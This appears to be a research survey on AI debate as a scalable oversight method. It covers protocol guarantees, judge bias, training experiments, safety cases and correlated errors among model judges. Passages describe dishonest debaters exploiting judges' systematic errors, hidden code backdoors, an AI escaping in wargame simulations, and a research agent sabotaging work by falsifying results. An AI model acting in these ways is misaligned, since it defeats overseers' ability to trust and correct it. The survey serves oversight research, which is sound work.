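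They concluded that an overseer can trust an argument only if checking random parts of it would probably expose a flaw. The argument must therefore be either short compared with the effort available or robust enough to stay correct unless many of its parts are wrong. They believe that many important decisions have no argument of either kind. Each of the two main theoretical responses to obfuscation corresponds to one of these conditions.

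### Writing out every step

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, one assistant must write out its whole argument in steps that a human could judge. The other assistant names a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

The protocol protects the honest side against a stronger opponent as well as against obfuscation. If solving the problem takes *T* steps, the protocol guarantees that an honest assistant can win with effort that grows as *T* log *T*, only slightly faster than *T* itself, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. A stronger liar can choose the most plausible false step, but it still has to write that step down, and an honest critic that checks every step will reach it.

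The protocol requires the assistants to predict very accurately how a human would judge each step. If those judgments vary from person to person, small shifts in them must also have little effect on the final answer. The answer's sensitivity to these shifts, *K*, can be as large as the number of steps, *T*. The judge's queries grow with *K*², so the protocol saves the judge work only if *K* is well below the square root of *T*.

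Even when *K* is 1, the published protocol's constants require about 20 million samples of human judgment on the disputed step. A Lean version of the proof uses different constants.

The main obstacle is the length of the argument. *Doubly-Efficient Debate* covers only problems for which someone could write out the whole argument, and its companion piece, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, explains why writing it out may be impractical. A model may solve a problem quickly using learned shortcuts, while the argument a human can check is far longer. If the length grew with the cube of the number of steps the model takes, a thousand steps would become a billion. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) compare the requirement to making a programmer document every piece of code so thoroughly that the documentation already answers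 any plausible criticism.

The assistants could save effort by arguing in their own compact terms and expanding only the disputed step, but this requires the critic to know which step to dispute. If those steps raise questions that neither assistant can answer, the defender can get one wrong without either side knowing which, so obfuscation is possible again.

The companion piece considers letting the critic test whether the defender can solve the kind of problem its argument relies on. In the factoring example, the critic could multiply two primes of its own and ask the defender which range contains a factor of the product. The critic would know the answer without factoring anything. This test works for only some kinds of problem.

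### Estimating where a flaw might be

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, June 2025) introduced a protocol in which the critic estimates probabilities and doesn't have to find the flaw. The defender, called the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims, and the critic, called the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in turn. It earns a reward for correctly identifying the direction of an error, in proportion to the size of the error. In the last round, human judgment settles the right answer.

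Suppose one of the proof's 200 steps is false and neither assistant knows which. The estimator can say that each step has a 99.5% chance of being true, and also that exactly one is false, so the proof fails. To gain anything, the prover has to find a step where the 99.5% estimate is wrong. It will almost certainly pick a true step, where the estimate is off by only half a percentage point, so it gains almost nothing. In the older protocol, the critic lost if it couldn't locate the flaw, but here the ignorance of both sides counts against the prover, which made the claim.

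Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees:

- An honest prover can secure a positive average reward against any estimator, however powerful. It needs to know the answers to its own subclaims, and its argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the parts can't overturn the conclusion.
- Whatever strategy a dishonest prover uses, some estimator can keep it from profiting on average, with an effort comparable to the prover's. This doesn't require the argument to be stable.

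The estimator's effort includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level, so it is "comparable" only when *q* is small. The factor is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten. The proof also builds the estimator out of calls to the prover's own strategy, which assumes that the estimator has access to whatever the prover can do. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an estimator that is a much weaker model.

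The guarantee against dishonest provers holds on average over many questions, so it suits a developer who wants a training reward better than an overseer who needs a verdict on one proof. It also shows only that a good estimator exists. The procedure used to prove this needs the right answers, so nobody can run it to build the estimator, and training would have to find one some other way.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, made an early attempt at the protocol with small models of one to eight billion parameters, using questions about long reading passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover barely changed from its starting behaviour. In one debate they reproduce, the subclaims had drifted from the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimates stayed close to 50%. Because neither model learned its role, the experiment didn't test whether the protocol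 prevents obfuscation.

### Arguments that small errors can overturn

Stability determines which honest arguments the protocol can reward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure it with a number ρ. If each part of an argument has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, whatever the pattern of errors. They published this definition in July 2026, after three of the paper's later authors found a mistake in the original definition that affected the main theorem.

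One of their examples is the claim that most studies of a drug show it works. If two-thirds of the studies support the drug, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, so ρ is 4. Li and colleagues contrast a similar case with one in which 50 of 99 papers support a claim, so a single faulty paper could reverse the result.

Li and colleagues also show how stability helps a critic that doesn't know where the flaw is. Their critic picks one of the supporting papers at random and challenges it. If the majority claim is false, at least a quarter of those papers must be wrong, so the critic has at least a one in four chance of choosing a bad one. When an argument has several levels, the critic's overall chance is the product of its chances at each level. The table applies their formula to an argument with three levels of the same structure, and also includes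 a proof in which every step is necessary.

| How the parts support the claim | ρ | Highest chance that the conclusion is wrong if each part has a 0.5% chance | Minimum chance that one debate exposes a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of 99 papers agree, and the majority decides | about 4 | 2% | 1 in 64 |
| 50 of 99 papers agree, and the majority decides | 50 | 25% | 1 in 125,000 |
| All 200 steps of a proof must hold | 200 | 100% | 1 in 8 million |

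The bottom row is the obfuscated proof again, in which every step is 99.5% likely to be true but the theorem is certainly false. A sound proof of the same form is just as unstable, and prover-estimator debate can't distinguish the two, so it rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety. The protocol won't lead the overseer to accept the flawed proof, but it also won't help the overseer recognise a sound one. For arguments of this kind, the reward gap disappears because the judge rejects the sound ones too.

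The prover needs only one stable version of its argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving showed that a stable version exists when enough independent pieces of evidence support the claims that humans judge directly. This condition fits questions about drugs or economic policy better than step 112, where the conclusion may depend on a single fact about the group. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking for proofs of mathematical subclaims that a program such as Lean can verify, and using debate for the other subclaims.

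A better protocol of the same kind wouldn't remove this limit. Li and colleagues designed one in which the critic can win by showing that the defender's argument is too sensitive to small errors, and in which honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Its guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, but it works for exactly the same class of stable arguments. They also prove that no protocol can find a flawed subclaim with substantially fewer queries if it treats human judgment as a black box, using people's judgments but no knowledge of how they reach them. Further progress would have to use some structure in human judgment that is missing from the existing theory.

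### How a weaker judge fares

These protocols reduce a dispute to a narrow question and assume that the judge can answer it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies how an overseer's success rate changes as its opponents become more capable. It uses four games in which one model plays the overseer and another tries to defeat it. It measures each model's general ability by its Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. A 400-point Elo lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

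Engels and colleagues also gave each model a separate score for each role in each game and fitted lines relating those scores to general ability. From the lines, they estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 points above it:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right side after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As a group of five villagers, identify the one hidden enemy | 13.5% |
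| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden fault that the opponent added to a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate looks far safer than the other games partly because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, whereas random players almost never win the others. An accuracy of 51.7% corresponds to a reward gap of only about 0.03.

The estimates also go beyond the data. The models' general scores ranged from 1103 to 1377, so no pair was 400 points apart. Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines and assumed that oversight would happen in stages where that helped. In staged oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next, and every stage has to succeed. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

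An overseer may learn more from how judges' accuracy changes with model ability than from the percentages. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, stronger models were better judges, but judges did about equally well whether strong or weak models were debating. Two other question sets gave similar results, while on a fourth, ability made little difference in either role. Each set had only 20 questions.

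One model argued both sides of each debate, so better rebuttals may have cancelled any improvement in lying, as self-play is supposed to ensure. The result therefore doesn't show what happens when one debater is stronger than the other. For evenly matched debaters, it suggests that an overseer would gain more from a better judge than from better assistants. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that a critic helps only if the judge checks its objections. However, Khan and colleagues, whose debaters differed in both the underlying model and how arguments were selected, found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, so better assistants may help on some tasks.

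In Backdoor Code, ability helped the attacker more than the inspector. Stronger models succeeded more often because more of their altered programs passed the original tests but failed on an input the attacker had chosen. Among these programs, inspectors caught the stronger models' backdoors about as often as the weaker models', so the stronger attackers weren't better at hiding a flaw. The attackers also always knew where the flaw was, because they had to supply the input that triggered it, whereas an obfuscated argument works even when its maker doesn't know which step is false.

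## Whether honesty is the winning strategy, and whether training finds it

A critic that can find the flaw in step 112 has a reason to report it only if reporting earns at least as much reward as any alternative. Theorists try to design rules under which honesty always earns the most. Their guarantees differ in strength, but all of them describe which strategy is best and don't establish whether training will find it.

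### What "honesty wins" can mean

The most familiar version of the claim that honesty wins is that honesty is a best reply to honesty. If the critic plays honestly, the defender can't gain by lying, and vice versa, so honest play is an equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, honest play also guarantees each assistant a minimum reward against any opponent. But some other strategy might do better against an opponent that lies, and the game may have other equilibria in which the assistants aren't honest.

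In a stronger version, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. An honest defender then doesn't need to predict how its critic will behave.

Prover-estimator debate has a third kind of guarantee against dishonest provers. Every dishonest strategy has some reply that defeats it, but the reply can depend on the strategy. Game theorists associate this with Stackelberg games, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds. The weakness is that two players who keep adapting to each other can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, where every move has a reply that beats it but no move beats all the others. A critic that has learned to defeat the current defender may therefore be useless against the next version. Li and colleagues argue that training is much more stable and tractable when honesty is dominant,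 but they offer no experiment to support this.

### A critic that can object to fragile arguments

The protocol makes honesty the dominant strategy by changing the critic's task. The defender answers the question, breaks its argument into subclaims, and says which subclaims are true. The critic then calculates how easily errors in the subclaims could overturn the conclusion. If the argument is more fragile than the rules allow, the defender loses immediately. Otherwise the critic picks one subclaim at random, favoring the more important ones, and the defender breaks it down in the same way. After a fixed number of levels, a person judges the remaining claim, and the defender wins if the person agrees with it.

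If most of the 99 papers don't support the defender's claim but it says that 66 do, it must have misdescribed at least 17, so checking one of the 66 at random catches the lie about a quarter of the time. If it says that only 50 do, it may have misdescribed just one, and the critic would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The rules therefore let the critic win by pointing out how fragile the majority is.

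The critic needs to know only the structure of the argument, not which papers are misdescribed, so the same honest strategy works against every defender. The honest defender's strategy is also fixed. It finds a sturdy argument and describes each part truthfully, and it wins every time as long as such an argument exists and the judge is reliable.

A liar still wins most individual debates. With three levels of argument, a debate may expose the liar only once in 64 times, so the reward gap could be as small as 0.016. Running the debate 293 times and rejecting the answer if it fails even once would catch the liar with 99% probability. That takes 293 human judgments, whereas the full argument has 970,299 claims at its bottom level.

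This rule requires a very reliable judge. If the judge makes random errors on 1% of the final claims, an honest defender will fail at least once in about 95% of such series. The developer would have to compare failure rates instead, which would be about 1% for the honest defender and 2.5% for the liar.

For some arguments, no protocol can do much better. Li and colleagues prove that if an argument has *d* levels and the subclaims at each level have a sensitivity of ρ, a method that is right with probability 1 − ε must consult human judgment at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^*d* times. A proof whose 200 steps must all hold has one level and a sensitivity of 200. A method that is right 95% of the time, whether the proof is sound or flawed, must therefore consult human judgment at least 180 times.

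If a method checks 20 of the 200 steps of a sound proof, it must check some step no more than 10% of the time. An otherwise identical proof that fails only at that step will usually get the same verdict. This holds even when the critic is honest and can see the whole proof from the start.

The bound treats human judgment as a black box, so it doesn't cover a critic that understands linear groups and therefore knows where to look in the proof. Li and colleagues suggest a better protocol might use the critic's ability to solve the same problems as the defender, but nobody has yet turned this into a general guarantee.

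### When the judge's mistakes follow a pattern

These theorems also assume that the judge makes no mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that formal analyses of debate treat human judgments as defining what is correct. If the judge wrongly believes that the group in step 112 is linear, it counts as linear within the theory, and an assistant that says so counts as honest. The paper's own guarantees instead require estimating, for each application, how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly.

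Systematic mistakes by the judge can reverse the reward gap, while random ones weaken it. In the 99-paper example, the defender chooses which papers to rely on. If it knows of 17 unsupportive papers that the judge would wrongly accept as supportive, it can use them to complete its false majority, and the chance of catching it falls from a quarter to zero. Suppose the judge also wrongly rejects three of the 66 papers that an honest defender relies on. The honest defender then loses about 5% of its debates while the liar loses none, so training favours lying. An honest defender could leave out those three papers if it has enough others, but the liar has more to choose from because it can use unsupportive papers as well as supportive ones.

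Fragile arguments are easier to exploit in this way, because a liar needs only one suitable error to pass off a flawed proof but at least 17 to build the false two-thirds majority. Needing many errors offers less protection if they have a common cause, such as a judge who believes any paper with impressive statistics. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that debate may fail because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

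Researchers foresaw several versions of the problem. Irving and colleagues asked whether any argument could change the judge's mind once the judge believed a false opening statement. The reply might depend on a premise that both assistants accept but the judge doesn't, and the debate might never return to that premise because it follows only one line of argument. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) adds that debaters might find a "bug" in the human judge, or use bribes and threats, which work as long as the judge believes the debater could carry them out.

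In a February 2026 talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sketched how debaters can exploit a judge's systematic errors by steering arguments towards them. His partial remedy is to replace the single judge with a jury, which helps if the jurors' errors are relatively independent. If each of 11 jurors has a 60% chance of being right, a majority is right about 75% of the time. But if a shared bias lowers each juror's chance to 40%, the majority is right only about 25% of the time, which is worse than a single juror.

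In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased and context-sensitive judgment among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. They argue that researchers have barely examined the human judgments that training depends on.

### Rhetoric that works for either side

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured how far such biases can sway human judges. The debates were about detective stories with known solutions, with one model accusing the culprit and the other accusing an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a bias by repeating an early framing, adding length, using jargon or including logical fallacies. The debaters were told not to invent facts. Each of 369 people read one debate, either the original or a version with one side rewritten, and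 judged which suspect was guilty.

The rewriting moved verdicts towards the side that used it by an average of 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. If the side accusing the innocent suspect used it, a shift of that size would reduce the share of judges choosing correctly from, for example, 60% to about 51%. The separate estimates for the four tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant.

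Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and moved none the other way. The result is therefore an estimate of the effect of tactics already selected to work, and ordinary, clumsy rhetoric may have less effect. But training also selects for whatever persuades the judge, over many more attempts, so it could find stronger tactics.

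In each debate, only one side used a tactic. If both sides learn to write at length or use jargon, the effects may partly cancel, making the debate worse without consistently biasing the judge towards the wrong answer. Fallacies are less symmetrical, because only a debater willing to mislead would misrepresent its opponent's argument.

### A little checking can make things worse

An obvious defence is to let the judge check some of the facts. In a small experiment with debates about invented countries, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B argued, one for the right answer and one for the wrong one. Only the debaters had the description of each country, but the judge could ask another copy whether the description supported a particular statement. These are the shares of debates that the dishonest side won:

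| Questions the judge could ask | Llama 3.3 70B as judge | Llama 3 8B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

Sometimes the judge checked a statement from the dishonest side that was true but irrelevant, and took the confirmation as support for that side's whole case. The weaker judge was especially prone to this. At other times, the checker wrongly contradicted the honest side. For example, the judge asked whether one party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description recorded the payment but not whether it was disputed, and the checker answered "no" when it should have replied that the text didn't address the question.

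Better instructions for the checker might fix the second problem. The first could easily arise with step 112, where a defender might fill its case with real quotations about linear groups, none of which shows that this particular group is linear. An overseer with time to check only one quotation would find it accurate. With 20 questions, the stronger judge made no mistakes in 39 debates, so the harm seems to come from checking a few points and reading too much into them.

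Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a partial remedy that starts with the full procedure a debate abbreviates. That procedure would consult people wherever the argument needs human judgment, but it is impractical to run. It includes choices such as when to consult people, whether to show them counterarguments and how to train them, and a better way of skipping steps won't correct bad choices. The developer therefore has to make the full procedure tolerate human error first, which requires some assumption about how often people are wrong.

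### An attempt to train the theory's players

Even with a perfect judge, training may not reach the strategy that a theorem describes. Guan and Hou's small-scale test of prover-estimator debate shows one way this can happen. Stronger models stood in for the human judge and decided whether the final subclaims were true. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities, using the Brier score, the squared difference between an estimate and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). They updated the estimator every round and the prover every fifth round, rewarding the prover mainly for finding subclaims that the estimator had misjudged.

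An estimator that always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. If 60% of the subclaims are true, always saying 60% lowers the score only to 0.24. The estimator can't do much better until it can tell true subclaims from false ones, and in this experiment its scores never steadily improved. A few perfect scores in a comparison run without training came from cases where the estimator had failed to give a valid probability.

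The agents hadn't settled into the theory's equilibrium or, as far as the measurements show, into any other. Guan and Hou describe some of the agents' behaviour as a collapse into "non-informative equilibria", but an estimator that always outputs 50% should be easy to beat. A prover that can identify a true subclaim can gain by reporting that the estimate is too low, because the estimate is off by 50 percentage points. This prover's average reward stayed near or below zero, so either it couldn't identify true subclaims or it hadn't learned to use that information.

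The failures reinforced one another. Drift in the prover's subclaims made the verdicts on them noisy, which made it harder for the estimator to learn accurate probabilities. Without a competent estimator, the prover's reward gave it little information about how to improve.

Guan and Hou consider this a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn. But their models were small and their debates shallow, so scale could also explain it, and they don't think the results refute the protocol. They recommend building up the game in stages. A developer would first train the estimator on subclaims that a program can check, until its probabilities are accurate, and only then let the prover adapt to it. Tests with deliberately hidden flaws would come last.

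### Losses that a critic could have avoided

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, model the learning problem mathematically. For each question in a long series, the defender proposes an answer, the two assistants argue, and the judge gives a verdict. The assistants know some general facts about how the judge might behave, but they have to discover which arguments this judge accepts. They never see the right answer, only the verdict. The model measures performance by how many wrong answers the defender proposes.

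A critic's loss is the number of debates in which the judge sides with the defender. In the worst case, even the best critic could lose every debate, because the defender might always give the right answer and support it with an argument that no reply can defeat. Worst-case loss therefore can't be used to compare critics.

Lechner and colleagues propose measuring regret instead, which leaves out debates the critic could not have won. They prove that the number of wrong answers is at most the sum of the defender's and the critic's regret. So if both assistants keep their regret low, the defender is usually right, even though neither sees an answer key.

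A small example shows the difference. The same yes-or-no question comes up 1,000 times, and the defender has two arguments to choose from. One leads the judge to the right answer whatever the critic says, and the other leads the judge to believe the critic. The defender doesn't know which is which, so it starts with a random answer and a random argument, and changes the combination only when it loses.

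Suppose the critic always agrees with the defender. One time in four, the defender starts with the wrong answer and the second argument. The judge accepts because the critic agrees, so the defender never has a reason to change. The expected number of wrong answers is therefore at least 250. A critic that always disagrees exposes every combination except the right answer with the first argument, and the defender gives at most 1.5 wrong answers on average. The two critics have the same worst-case loss, but the one that always disagrees has lower regret.

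Training that rewards a critic for each win should avoid this trap, because the critic that always agrees wins at most one of the 1,000 debates, and none when the defender is stuck on the wrong answer. But the distinction still matters to a developer choosing between critics. A critic may lose 95% of its debates because the defender is nearly always right, or because the critic keeps missing errors. The developer can't tell which from the win rate alone, and measuring regret directly requires knowing which debates the critic could have won.

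Cooperating assistants can learn faster than opposed ones, even when the opposed ones have low regret. In another constructed example, opposed assistants that both minimise their worst-case regret can give wrong answers half the time, whereas cooperating assistants make at most one mistake. The judge in that example sometimes rejects a right answer if the critic objects, and a cooperating critic wouldn't object. However, the comparison assumes that both assistants want the right answer, and an overseer who turns to debate is unwilling to assume that.

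Wrong verdicts cause a disproportionate number of mistakes in this model, even when the assistants cooperate. In one example, the assistants make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many questions arrive, provided every verdict is correct. If 100 of 1,000 verdicts are wrong on average, the errors can be distributed so that any strategy makes at least 150 mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answer after each guess, a wrong label adds little more than one mistake in the long run. A debater that receives a wrong verdict never sees the right answer that would correct it.

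The damage also grows with the difficulty of the problem. If the best possible pair of assistants would make *d* mistakes while learning from a perfect judge, then with *k* wrong verdicts the number of mistakes can rise in proportion to *k* × *d*. Lechner and colleagues also give a method, based on majority voting, that keeps the average number below 16*kd*. These are worst-case results for simple mathematical games, and language models may do better in practice. But they give reason to doubt that a judge who is usually right will train a defender that is at least as reliable.

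### From winning debates to an honest system in use

A developer who wants to rely on debate has to connect all of this to the behaviour of the model it deploys. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving, 2025) sets out what that argument would have to establish. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The argument rests on four claims:

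1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The agent won't become much less honest while it is in use.
4. The setting in which it works can tolerate some errors.

A companion post of the same name lists what is needed to support these claims. The first claim needs exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that training has tried enough alternatives to find better strategies where they exist. Guan and Hou's prover would not meet this requirement, since its behaviour hardly changed. High scores alone wouldn't be enough, because a model could do well against a weak opponent without having found the best strategy.

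The second claim depends on a solution to obfuscated arguments and on good human input. Li and colleagues' protocol solves the problem of obfuscated arguments only for questions with sturdy arguments, and the experiment with detective stories suggests that good human input is hard to guarantee. If judges have predictable weaknesses, an agent can become excellent at the game by exploiting them, so progress on the first claim would undermine the second.

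To support the third claim, the developer keeps training the agent through debate while it is in use. New kinds of work can bring out behaviour that earlier training never tested, and continued training gives the developer a chance to correct it. The argument also needs the fourth claim because this correction comes after the agent has acted.

The companion post accordingly limits its conclusion to low-stakes settings. An agent that is honest about 99% of its results could still choose which 1% to falsify. If each false result does little damage, continued training may correct the agent before much harm accumulates, but being mostly honest isn't enough when a single false result can cause a disaster.

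## When both assistants miss the same error

An honest critic can only report flaws it sees. Suppose the defender and the critic both assume the group in step 112 is linear, because both learned the same mistaken generalisation in training. The critic sees nothing wrong with step 112 and objects to step 87 instead. The defender answers the objection, the judge finds that step 87 holds, and the proof passes without anyone mentioning linearity.

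An honest critic may doubt the conclusion of an obfuscated argument even if it can't tell which step is wrong. But when both assistants miss the same error, neither doubts the conclusion, so better rules for challenging claims don't help.

The judge may still become more confident. In the earlier reward-gap example, the judge accepts 80% of sound work and 44% of flawed work. A judge who knows these rates and starts at 50% should give an accepted proof about a 65% chance of being sound. But the 44% is an average over all kinds of flaw. If the only flaws this proof might contain are ones the critic can't see, the judge will accept flawed proofs as often as sound ones, and the judge's estimate should stay at 50%.

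In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, confident verdicts after a debate were more reliable than the rest. But those debates always included an advocate for the true statement, so they can't show how reliable a judge's confident verdicts are when both assistants are wrong.

### How often two checks fail together

Suppose that each of two checks misses a share *p* of flaws. For each flaw, record a 1 for a check that misses it and a 0 for a check that catches it. The error correlation ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two checks' records, and

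share of flaws that both miss = *p*² + ρ × *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term is the share of errors that two independent checks would both miss. The second term is the covariance of the two records, since each record has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*).

If two checks each miss 20% of flaws and their misses are independent, both miss 4% of flaws. If their misses have a correlation of 0.77, both miss about 16%. The second check then catches only 18% of the flaws that got past the first, instead of 80%.

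A defender that reviews its own proof before submitting it acts as the first check, so the critic sees only the flaws that survived that review. The critic's chance of finding one of these is (1 − *p*)(1 − ρ), which is *f* in the reward-gap formula. With the judge from the earlier example and a critic that reports everything it finds, the reward gap is 0.48 if the two checks are independent and 0.11 if their correlation is 0.77.

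The figure of 0.77 is only an illustration, taken from research on forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no Metaculus forecasting questions with known outcomes. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and was 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

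This measure can exaggerate shared blind spots, because both errors are calculated from the same outcome. Two models that answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors just because neither could predict the future. The joint-miss formula requires the correlation between misses, which may well be lower.

### Whether better models make more varied mistakes

Counting how often two models agree is misleading, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures agreement beyond what the models' accuracies would produce by chance. The score is 0 for models that agree only as often as chance predicts. Two wrong answers count as agreement only to the extent that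 the models favour the same wrong option.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy on multiple-choice questions and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. They did not test debate, but name it as a setting for future work.

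Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, where each question had three wrong options, they did so 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On a leaderboard of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Coming from the same company raised agreement there by about seven percentage points, and sharing an architecture by about eight. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture.

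Random choice is a lenient baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. The figures also don't show how often both models are wrong, so they can't supply a value for ρ. They are still relevant to what a judge would see. Two assistants that choose different wrong answers will disagree, which warns the judge and gives each a chance to expose the other's error, but the judge gets no warning if they choose the same wrong answer.

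The judge may miss the error too. When Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers, each gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%).

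### Audits of model juries

Several 2026 papers measured error correlation directly in juries of models, which judge the same items separately and then vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority answer counted as correct. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39. Kohli converted this into a number of independent votes with the formula

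effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ),

where *k* is the number of judges. The nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes.

All nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time instead of the predicted 99.99%, so an overseer who assumed independence would trust them too much. Differences in difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained little of the shortfall. But people did disagree about many of these pairs, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings that most people did not choose.

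Stronger AI judges had more errors in common. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Among the six leading models in the study, the average error correlation was 0.42 for models from different companies and 0.40 for the three Gemini models. Choosing a judge from another company therefore made errors no more independent than choosing another Gemini model.

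Model family mattered more in *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling product data. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. Together, the 21 judge configurations were still worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

Asking one model repeatedly is worse than asking different models. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled several verdicts from the same model and found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Five votes from the smallest Qwen3 model raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

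Using two different kinds of model may not prevent shared errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no reasoning. On the errors Jev was most confident about, language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors were independent. Human raters had disagreed with one another on most of these items, so part of the overlap may again reflect doubtful labels.

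The table applies the joint-miss formula to some of these correlations, assuming that each check misses 20% of flaws.

| The two checks | ρ | Flaws that both miss | Share of the first check's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 4% | 80% |
| Different families, labelling products | 0.34 | 9% | 53% |
| Nine models, mostly from different families, comparing sentences | 0.39 | 10% | 49% |
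| GPT, Claude and Grok models, comparing responses | 0.56 | 13% | 35% |
| One model, sampled repeatedly | 0.66 to 0.97 | 15% to 20% | 27% to 2% |

These correlations come from models judging short items, so they are only a rough guide to how two models would search a long proof for flaws.

### Equal strength or separate blind spots

Self-play makes the assistants equally strong but gives them the same blind spots. Two different models may have different blind spots, but one may also be stronger than the other.

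Hossain and colleagues found that errors were most independent between models of very different strength. The errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. But the small models were right only about 66% of the time, compared with 89% for the leading ones.

If two checks miss different shares of flaws, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share that both miss is

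*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose the defender misses 20% of flaws. If a critic also misses 20%, and its misses have a correlation of 0.56 with the defender's, both miss about 13% of flaws. If a weaker critic misses 40%, but the correlation is 0.07, both miss only about 9%. At that lower correlation, the weaker critic would have to miss more than about 58% of flaws to leave more undetected than the first critic does.

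But a weaker critic may also be worse at demonstrating the flaws it finds, which lowers *a* in the reward-gap model.

Independence may still help more in a debate than in a vote. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the jury's effective votes doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok by themselves. A majority can outvote the one model that noticed the problem, whereas in a debate a single sound objection can be enough if the judge can check it.

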